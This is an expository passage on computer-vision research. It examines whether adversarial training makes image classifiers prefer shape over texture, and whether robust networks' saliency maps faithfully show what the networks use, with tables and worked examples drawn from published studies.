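The same pictures could be used to test the penalty view against the data view. Because a program draws them, researchers would know exactly which small changes lead to another possible picture, without estimating them with an autoencoder. They could train one network with a penalty on the whole input gradient, a second with a penalty on only the part that follows the data, and a third with a penalty on only the rest. If the data view is right, the third network will have clean maps and much of the robustness of the first,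 while the second will gain little of either. If the overall size of the gradient matters instead, the second and third should improve about equally when their gradients shrink by the same amount relative to the margin.

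## Whether the preference is really for shape

If adversarial training teaches networks to use shape, and not only to ignore texture, it should improve their accuracy on cue-conflict pictures and also on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain no misleading texture.

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50) and of XCiT transformers. Adversarial training used a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets for the convolutional networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for the transformers. Each network sorted 17 sets of unusual pictures into the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. Between four and ten people had labelled each set in earlier experiments.

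### Gains on silhouettes but not on line drawings

The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-50s on seven of these sets. For cue-conflict pictures, only the shape's class counts as correct.

| Pictures | Standard | ℓ2 budget 3 | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.0% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
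| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 91.6% |
| Stylised | 34.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 56.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 66.1% |

Training against either kind of attack gives very similar results. It more than doubles accuracy on cue-conflict pictures and improves it on silhouettes, but barely changes it on edge drawings and sketches. Out of 160 pictures of each type, the ℓ2 network recognised 20 more silhouettes than the standard network, but only three more edge drawings.

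This result is odd for a network that has learned to use outlines, because edge drawings show inner contours as well as the outline, and people find them easier than silhouettes. Lower general accuracy does not explain it, since accuracy on colour and greyscale photographs from the same categories fell only from 97.2% to 92.8%. Silhouettes are large filled areas and edge drawings are thin lines, so the network may have become better at using large areas, whether or not it uses their outlines.

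Reduced contrast did the most damage, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The standard ResNet-50 outperforms people on low-contrast pictures, but the robust one gets less than half as many right as people do.

Gavrikov and colleagues also showed that adversarial training makes transformers favour shape when shape and texture conflict. The smallest XCiT rose from 25.5% to 46.8% on cue-conflict pictures. But it rose only from 61.9% to 63.8% on silhouettes, and it got worse on edge drawings (37.5% to 31.9%) and stylised pictures (57.8% to 48.8%). A model can evidently shift a lot on the cue-conflict test while barely improving on pictures that lack the original texture.

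One result does suggest more human-like vision. Error consistency, which measures how closely a network's mistakes match a person's, rose from 17.9% to 23.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 attacks.

To explain the mixed results, Gavrikov and colleagues add to the frequency account the observation that an attacked photograph has nearly the same mix of frequencies as the original. Adversarial training therefore trains a network further on that mix and may make it worse at handling others. This fits the drops in accuracy at low contrast and on pictures with only high frequencies. They also report that accuracy consistently fell on low-frequency pictures, but the ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 attacks improved slightly on them. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why stylised pictures became easier for convolutional networks and harder for transformers.

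### Why one score is 44% and another 70%

Chen and colleagues reported a shape bias of 70.4% for a ResNet-50 with the same ℓ2 budget, which seems to contradict the 44.0% in the table. The two scores divide by different totals. If S, T and N are the numbers of answers that name the shape, the texture and neither, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{S}{S+T+N},\qquad \text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}$$

The two papers also differ slightly in which pictures they count. Gavrikov and colleagues' percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 1,280, so they apparently include the 80 pictures whose shape and texture don't conflict, which Chen and colleagues left out.

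We can convert one score into the other if we assume that each network labelled 60 of those 80 pictures correctly. The robust network gave 563 correct answers in all, so 503 of them were shape answers on the conflicting pictures. Its shape bias of 70.4% then means that about 714 of its answers (503/0.704) named either the shape or the texture. The same calculation for the standard network starts from 223 correct answers and a shape bias of 22.2%.

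| Answers to the 1,200 conflicting pictures (estimates) | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 163 | 503 |
| Texture | 571 | 211 |
| Neither | 466 | 486 |
| Shape answers as a share of all pictures | 14% | 42% |
| Shape bias | 22% | 70% |

The estimates assume that the two teams' networks are interchangeable, which may not be true. But the combined shape and texture totals, 734 and 714, are within the range of 669 to 877 that Chen and colleagues found. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a direct count of a standard ResNet-50's answers. The network named the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%, close to the 13.6% and 47.6% estimated here.

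So both scores can be right. Shape answers roughly tripled, and texture answers fell by almost two thirds. Even if only the texture answers had fallen, shape bias would have doubled, to 163/(163 + 211), or 44%. (The robust network's accuracy is also 44%, by coincidence.) The extra shape answers may not show a stronger preference for shape either, because a network that responds less to texture must base its answer on something else in the picture.

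### What else is in a cue-conflict picture

Burgert and colleagues argue that style transfer copies more than texture. A boat repainted in the style of a chair also takes on the chair's colours and some of its contours, so a classifier that labels it "chair" could be responding to local shape.

Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole image while the object's shape takes up only part of it. Convolutional networks combine local evidence from across the image. They may therefore classify these images by texture because there is more of it, even if they have no general preference for texture.

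Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect of the background by gradually fading it to white. In a procedure adapted from research on children, each trial used three pictures: a reference, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. Whichever of the other two produced internal responses closer to the reference's counted as the network's choice, so every trial gave either a shape or a texture choice.

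A standard ResNet-50 chose the shape match in 2% of trials when the background was fully textured and in slightly more than half when it was white. Two transformers reached 70% to 80%. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they used the ordinary classification procedure instead of comparing internal responses, so the comparison method did not cause it.

In these trials, the matching shapes occupied the same pixels, and even a ResNet-50 with random weights strongly favoured shape. So the researchers repeated the white-background test with the objects in random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. But with unfamiliar shapes and textures, the networks preferred shape less strongly, and several favoured texture when the objects were large. Fading the background therefore removes a good part of the texture bias, but the result still depends on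 the objects.

Both teams also questioned the human results. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking icons of category silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. This could have inflated the measured human shape bias of 95.9%, but it cannot affect a comparison between two networks.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is missing. They chose 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and changed them in four ways:

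- Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid of patches, to disrupt global shape.
- Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, to disrupt local shape.
- Smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, to reduce texture.
- Converting the picture to grey, to remove colour.

Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

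| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 with modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on local shape by this measure. Removing texture hurts its performance about as much as disrupting global shape does. The modern recipe, which trains the network for longer on more varied images, greatly reduces its dependence on local shape, so the network's design cannot be the only cause.

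However, the test does not rank the cues fairly, because it removes more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture in a picture, while a 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A network could lose less accuracy after smoothing than after shuffling simply because much of the texture is still there.

Shuffling also adds artificial edges between patches. To check their effect, the researchers drew the same edges over unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these pictures and 0.07 on shuffled ones. So the edges alone lower the score considerably, and shuffling the patches as well lowers it much further.

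People lost only about 3% of their accuracy under the 3 by 3 shuffle, which leaves pieces large enough to contain a whole head. The shuffle may therefore be too mild to show whether an observer uses the overall outline.

Burgert and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks in their main experiments or supplement. Their results show that "texture bias" describes standard networks poorly, but they do not show what adversarial training changes.

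Zhang and Zhu tested robust networks on shuffled pictures, as did Chen and colleagues, and these networks usually lost more accuracy than standard ones. But a network that relies on coarse detail would also do badly if the shuffle broke up that detail. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), ResNet-50s trained to be most sensitive to low frequencies lost a lot of accuracy on shuffled CIFAR pictures, as adversarially trained ones did. A large loss under shuffling therefore does not show whether a network relies on an object's outline or on large patterns of any kind.

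### Other ways to raise shape bias

The usual training recipe also contributes to texture bias. It crops each photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of the image, and enlarges that part. This often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture visible. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with and without these crops, and with other simple changes to the pictures.

| Training pictures | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
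|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Central crops | 16.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops, with noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Larger random crops, with noise, blur and altered colours | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network in the last row, which was also trained for three times as long, is almost as shape-biased as an adversarially trained one. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, whereas adversarial training barely changed sketch accuracy in Gavrikov and colleagues' tests. The two teams scored sketches differently, but their results suggest that networks with similar shape biases can differ in how well they recognise shapes.

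Convolutional networks have no particular difficulty learning shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained them on large letters made of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This supports Geirhos and colleagues' evidence that the preference for texture comes largely from the training images.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, obtained an even higher shape bias by imitating how human sight develops from birth to age 25. Early in training, they blurred the pictures and removed almost all the colour. They also removed the weakest frequency components to imitate an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast. They gradually eased these restrictions as training continued.

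On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34%, and three versions of the developmental training gave 70%, 83% and 90%. The contrast restriction had the largest effect, raising shape bias to 73% by itself, compared with 41% for blurring alone. This is compatible with the removal view, since weak components are presumably easy for an attack to overwhelm. A preference for shape may depend on discarding weak signals as well as fine detail.

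All three networks also had a higher shape bias than the adversarially trained network in the comparison. How much this means depends on that network's attack budget, because shape bias rises with the budget. Lu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with budgets from 0.001 (about a quarter of 1/255) to 4/255, but they included only one in the shape-bias comparison and did not state its budget.

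Lu and colleagues then used pictures in which parts of a scene, such as a city or a forest, form the shape of an object. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden object 8.7% of the time, a network trained on stylised pictures 14.3%, and the most shape-biased developmental network 36.2%. The adversarially trained network's internal responses grouped these pictures mainly by scene, as the ordinary network's did, while the developmental networks' responses grouped them by hidden shape. They concluded that a high score on cue-conflict pictures does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape.

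### Whether the comparison survives a flawed test

Defenders of the shape view can reply that these flaws cancel out in a comparison. The standard and robust networks are tested on the same pictures, with the same textured backgrounds, so a rise in shape bias from 22% to 70% must reflect a change in the network. Kim and colleagues found that shape bias rises steadily with the attack budget, which strengthens this argument.

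Adversarial training does change how the networks respond to these pictures. But the pictures' flaws cancel out in the comparison only if they affect both networks equally. Suppose that a network adds up its evidence, with 3 units for the shape, 2 for the texture on the object and 2 for the texture in the background. It chooses texture by 4 to 3. If training halves its response to texture, it chooses shape by 3 to 2, although its response to shape has not changed. On a white background, the original network would already have chosen shape by 3 to 2, so the training would not have changed its answer.

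A direct test would show standard and adversarially trained networks the same cue-conflict pictures on white backgrounds, but Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment did not include adversarially trained networks. Silhouettes and line drawings offer a partial test because they have no competing texture, and adversarial training helps much less on them, or not at all. The defenders' reply therefore supports the claim that adversarial training changes the balance between shape and texture, but not that it makes networks better at using shape in general.

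In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested global shape more directly. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures use the same pieces, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. A network gets credit only if it labels both correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would achieve this about 1.2% of the time.

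A standard ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, and the best transformers got 77.8%. Networks that can only combine information within small patches scored no more than 5.5%, so the joins between pieces are not enough to reveal the answers. Among adversarially trained networks, shape bias rose with the attack budget, but the score on these pairs did not.

This test is the best evidence that the shift is not towards global shape, but it could miss a small gain. The scores correspond to whole numbers out of 72 pairs, and the standard ResNet-50 got 12 right, so a few extra correct pairs would be hard to tell from chance. Adversarial training also lowers general accuracy, which could hide an improvement in the use of arrangement. Still, scores on this test came nowhere near tripling, as shape answers did on cue-conflict pictures.

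Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, found a similar mismatch in networks trained on stylised pictures. Their test presents a photograph with two versions that have similar local patterns but a scrambled layout, and the task is to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly in 85.5% of trials, a standard ResNet-50 in 69.4%, and a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures in only 52.6%, despite its very high shape bias. Wen and colleagues compared the network's internal responses to the three pictures, so difficulty naming objects does not explain its low score.

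Training a network to distinguish intact pictures from scrambled ones raised its score to 98.6% but left its accuracy on stylised pictures almost unchanged, at 24.9% compared with 26.1% for the standard network. A network can therefore become much more sensitive to an object's overall layout without becoming better at ignoring texture.

### Separating global shape, local shape and coarse detail

Adversarial training might make networks better at using overall outlines, the contours of parts, or coarse detail in general. The most useful measurement would be the accuracy of robust networks on contour pictures with either thin or broad lines, and with the parts either in place or rearranged. Each part would have to stay whole when moved, so that rearranging changed only the global shape.

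| If the gain is in | Thin lines, in place | Thin lines, rearranged | Broad lines, in place | Broad lines, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | Rises | No rise | Rises | No rise |
| Local shape | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Coarse detail | No rise | No rise | Rises | Rises if the coarse patterns fit within a part |

Every version of a picture should have the same strong contrast, because robust networks do so badly at low contrast. Every version should also have the same dividing lines between parts, whether or not the parts have moved. The comparison should include networks trained with several attack budgets and an underfitted control like Zhang and Zhu's.

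The existing results suggest that adversarially trained networks prefer coarse detail rather than shape itself. The robust ResNet-50 gained on silhouettes, which are large and filled, but hardly at all on edge drawings, and adversarial training brought no gain on anagram pairs. The main evidence against this is that Gavrikov and colleagues found almost no gain on low-frequency pictures, although Zhang and Zhu found a very large one. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over several strengths of filtering, so pictures too blurred for any of the networks to recognise may have hidden a gain at milder strengths. Separate scores for each strength would show whether this explains the difference.

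## Whether the maps show what the network uses

A robust network's saliency map can trace a dog's outline even if the network labels the photograph by something else, such as the fur just inside that outline. Saying that the network "used" the bright pixels can mean three different things.

A plain saliency map uses the input gradient to measure sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients estimates contribution, which is the share of the current output that comes from a pixel, compared with a baseline such as a black picture. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also calls contributions "relevance". The tests on stylised and shuffled pictures instead measure reliance, which is how much accuracy the network would lose, over many pictures, without the information in a feature.

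### When a decisive feature has no gradient

The capped function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate Integrated Gradients has no slope once its input passes 1. To see what this does to a map, we can add a second, weak input and let the label be "yes" whenever the output is above 0.5:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,1)+0.1\,x_2$$

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 1.05.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
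| Gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Contribution, from a baseline of zero | 1 | 0.05 |
| Label if this input is set to zero | No | Yes |

A gradient map would show only x₂, although x₁ decides the label. SmoothGrad would help only if its noise often took x₁ below 1.

The softmax formula also flattens out when a network is confident, but this does less harm to the map. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is

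$$\nabla_x\log p_1=(1-p_1)\,(\nabla_x S_1-\nabla_x S_2)$$

so growing confidence by itself makes the whole map fainter without changing its pattern. Flattening inside the network is worse because it can hide some pixels and not others. Adversarial training might make this more common, since it rewards outputs that stay nearly constant around each picture.

### What survives when the network forgets everything

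A map can also look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by removing what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the class scores and working back towards the input image. They used 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

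Another test uses a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The table shows what happened to the maps when the weights became random.

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) | Changes |
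| Gradient times picture; Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation (discards negative gradients at each ReLU) | No visible change |

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM also passed the test with shuffled labels, and SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, although it produces some of the sharpest maps. Its maps cannot explain a network's decisions if they look the same when the network has learned nothing.

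When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps from before and after fell to zero almost immediately if the values kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps still looked much alike. Integrated Gradients and similar methods multiply by the input picture, so a bird in the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

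Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network and no training, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline may take any image of that outline as confirmation.

Even a plain gradient can draw edges without any learning. Take a row of pixels and a tiny network that applies one filter along the row and adds up the positive results:

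$$\ell=\sum_i\max(0,\;0.8\,x_{i+1}-x_i)$$

The weights 0.8 and −1 are arbitrary. If the pixels are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, the filter gives a negative result wherever neighbours are equal, so the gradient is zero there. The result is positive only at the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52). The gradient of the whole sum is (0, 0, −1, 0.8, 0, 0), which marks the edge exactly. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same effect for a 3 by 3 filter on an image, and suggested that something similar may happen in deeper convolutional networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that SmoothGrad maps of a randomised network become a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise.

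Zhang and Zhu's methods limit how much this weakens the case for robust networks' maps. They chose plain gradients and SmoothGrad because variants of the gradient had passed these tests. They also compared standard and robust networks of the same design on the same photographs, so the difference between the maps must come from the weights.

The textbook describes the randomisation test as necessary for a faithful map, but a map can pass it without being faithful. Adversarial training might smooth a network's early filters, as Chen and colleagues found in AlexNet, which would remove the noise that normally hides the edges. The map would then depend on the weights without showing which edges decided the label. One could check this by randomising only the last few layers of a robust network. If the outline remained, it would have little to do with how the network chooses a class.

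### Changing the map without changing any prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a different problem, which affects maps of the raw class score. Add the same function g(x) to the score of every class. The factor exp g(x) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula and cancels:

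$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_k\exp(S_k+g)}=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k\exp S_k}$$

Every probability and every prediction stays the same, but the gradient of each class score changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The cat score is 2x₁ and the dog score is −2x₁, so the second pixel affects neither score. Now suppose we add 50x₂ to both scores, and both pixels are 0.5.

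| | Original | With 50x₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 1 | 26 |
| Dog score | −1 | 24 |
| Probability of "cat" | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the cat score | (2, 0) | (2, 50) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "cat" | (0.48, 0) | (0.48, 0) |

Adding the same function g of the image to every class score does not change the network's answer, which depends only on the differences between the scores. But it can make a map of the cat score highlight a pixel that cannot affect the answer. If g were a weighted sum of many pixels, with weights that form a drawing of an elephant, every map of the cat score would show an elephant. Adversarial training does not rule this out, because its loss also depends only on the differences between the scores.

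The gradient of the log-probability is unaffected because it subtracts the average gradient of all the scores, which cancels ∇g. Zhang and Zhu used log-probabilities, so this objection doesn't apply to their maps. It also doesn't apply to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which computes its maps from negative log-probabilities instead of class scores.

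Maps computed from log-probabilities can still mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret also considered adding a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. A penalty on the input gradient would discourage such a ripple, but robustness alone would not, since the ripple adds at most 0.001 to the loss under any attack. Nobody has suggested that trained networks contain ripples this extreme, but the example shows that two networks can behave almost identically and have quite different maps.

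If training constrains the gradients of the class scores so little, it is odd that they look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the scores also act as an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like, much as in Grathwohl and colleagues' energy-based account. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with an extra term that changed how well this implicit model fit real pictures. The saliency maps became clearer when the term improved the fit and noisier when it worsened the fit. A gradient penalty also made the maps clearer.

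A separately trained classifier then labelled pictures generated by following each network's gradient. It recognised the intended class in 59% of the standard network's pictures, 73% with the better-fitting model, 80% with the gradient penalty, and 16% with the worse-fitting model. These results support the view that clear gradients follow the data. They also make a clear map of a class score harder to interpret, because it may describe what cats look like in general rather than how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

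### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to test a map is to blank out its brightest pixels and see whether the network still labels the picture correctly. But a picture full of blanks looks like nothing in the training set, and that alone may cause the network to mislabel it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures labelled 76.7% of undamaged pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. When the same design was trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way, it labelled 63.5% of damaged pictures correctly.

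Their test, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore works as follows.

1. Use the map to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures, and repeat with other shares.

The better the map, the more the new network's accuracy should fall. On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients of standard networks lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and no more than removing the pixels picked out by an edge detector. SmoothGrad also did no better than random removal, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better.

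Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, applied the test to adversarially trained networks. They used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss. They also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good map should preserve accuracy. In both tests, they scored each map by how much it improved on a random ranking.

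The scores generally rose with the attack budget used in training, except in the keep-and-retrain test for the plain gradient of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Networks with higher scores were usually less accurate on unaltered pictures.

Multiplying the gradient by the picture gave better scores than the gradient alone. Kim, Seo and Jeon thought this was because the product estimates a pixel's contribution, while the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. Blanking out a pixel is a large change, so maps of contribution score better on this test than maps of sensitivity.

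### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, provide the best evidence that robust networks' maps are more faithful. Their test, DiffROAR, keeps either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked k per cent of the pixels, blanks out the rest, and retrains on each version:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{top }k}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }k}$$

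A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

The experiments used four datasets: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Pictures | Network | Standard | Adversarially trained |
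|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | About the same as random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

For house numbers with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard one. When Shah and colleagues kept 5%, the top-ranked pixels of a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 gave about 40 points more accuracy than its bottom-ranked pixels. Larger attack budgets gave higher scores on all four collections.

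The result held across several network designs. With 20% of the pixels kept, standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5%, 2% and 1%, while versions trained against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 6/255 scored about 15%. The main tests used gradients of the raw class score, which are open to Srinivas and Fleuret's objection. But Shah and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 using gradients of the loss.

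### Pictures in which the answer is known

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in photographs, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each picture consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square with lines through it in both classes. The digit is on top in half of the pictures.

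Standard and robust networks both labelled 99.99% of the test pictures correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the square, the predictions stayed the same for almost every picture. So the networks used the digit, and a faithful map should highlight only the digit.

The robust networks' maps highlighted only the block containing the digit. The standard networks' maps also highlighted the block containing the square, and their gradients often showed digit-like patterns there. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and three other methods also highlighted the square in standard networks but not in robust ones.

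They explain this by "feature leakage", where one picture's map shows features that matter in other pictures. The digit can appear in either block, so the network must be able to detect it in both places. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The standard networks' maps then highlighted only the digit, as the explanation predicts.

They also tested whether the poor maps might come from traces of the networks' random starting weights, as Melamed and colleagues' analysis of two-layer networks might suggest. On the four collections, the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger. The starting weights therefore probably explain little of the noise in these networks, although the later layers could have amplified their traces and mixed them beyond recognition.

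### Why robust training stops the leakage

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each "picture" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers always equals the label, but the gradient of this sum is the same at all five positions, regardless of which one holds the label.

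Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, even with a little noise in the data. At least one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large everywhere the signal could appear and zero everywhere else. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier, but the standard networks they trained on the ten-number data did put equal weight on all five positions.

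A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.35 highlighted only the position of the actual signal. This may be because a plain sum of the numbers is easy to attack. An attacker who can move each of the five numbers by 0.35 can shift their sum by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the label. A safer classifier first moves each number towards zero by 0.5, setting any smaller than that to zero, and then adds up the results. For a signal of 1 in the third position, the plain sum and the safer classifier compare as follows.

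| Classifier | Gradient in the first five positions | Attack needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Sum after moving each number towards zero | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

The safer classifier does not respond to small changes where there is no signal, and this is also what cleans up its map.

The standard map in the example also measures sensitivity correctly, since the plain sum is sensitive to all five positions. It misleads only someone who reads it as a map of contributions. The safer classifier's map matches the contributions in this picture, but it does not show that the classifier would also respond to a signal of 1 in any of the other four positions. Over many pictures, the classifier relies on all five. Robust training therefore brings sensitivity closer to contribution, but a single map still does not show which positions the classifier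 relies on across pictures.

### Does retraining test the network or the data?

ROAR and DiffROAR score a map by training new networks, which may use different features from the network that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) says the score indicates the key features of the dataset more than it measures one network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks differ, but argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too.

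That reply is weakest when images contain several useful cues. Suppose a dog's outline and its fur each indicate the class. If a map highlights the outline, those pixels will score well even if the original network used the fur. Shah and colleagues defend the method by citing evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. But standard and robust networks of the same design differ considerably in how they use shape and texture, so this assumption is least safe for the networks discussed here. The retraining also seems to have involved no adversarial attacks. If so, DiffROAR tests a robust network's map with new standard networks.

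The positions of the missing pixels can also give a retrained network cues to the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. This could matter a lot for maps that look like outlines. If the top-ranked pixels form a drawing of a dog, a new network can learn to recognise the drawing, whatever colours remain inside it. That would raise a robust map's score in DiffROAR and keep-and-retrain. It should lower the score in ROAR, because a dog-shaped hole also identifies a dog. Kim, Seo and Jeon found improvements in ROAR as well, so this effect cannot explain all of the robust networks' advantage.

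However, ROAR is itself biased towards blurry maps, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. A network retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, but only 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels uses any information about a network. Scattered holes leave enough nearby pixels to fill in the gaps, while a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head.

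Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary saliency maps before using them to rank pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such problems, in 78 of 81. Without blurring, the roughness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods.

They gave a small example of how a score can improve while a map becomes uninformative. A picture has two pixels, and the first alone determines the class. Half of the networks depend on the first pixel and half on the second, and each network's map correctly ranks the pixel it depends on higher. Removing the top-ranked pixel therefore destroys the class information only half of the time. If we replace all the maps with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, removing the top-ranked pixel always destroys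 the class information and the score improves, but the map no longer shows which pixel the network depends on.

Song and colleagues did not test robust networks, but the bias could well affect them. Kim, Seo and Jeon described the gradients of ℓ2-trained networks as smooth and those of ℓ∞-trained networks as sparse and broken up. The ℓ2 networks did slightly better in ROAR, and the ℓ∞ networks did much better in keep-and-retrain. A bias toward smooth maps could explain the ROAR result even if both kinds of network had equally faithful maps.

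DiffROAR is less exposed to this bias. A blurred random map would score zero on average, because its top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels would be equally informative. But an edge detector might score well above zero, and Shah and colleagues compared their maps only with random rankings and those of linear models. A positive score therefore shows that a map ranks pixels useful for telling the classes apart above less useful ones, but a method that ignores the network might do the same.

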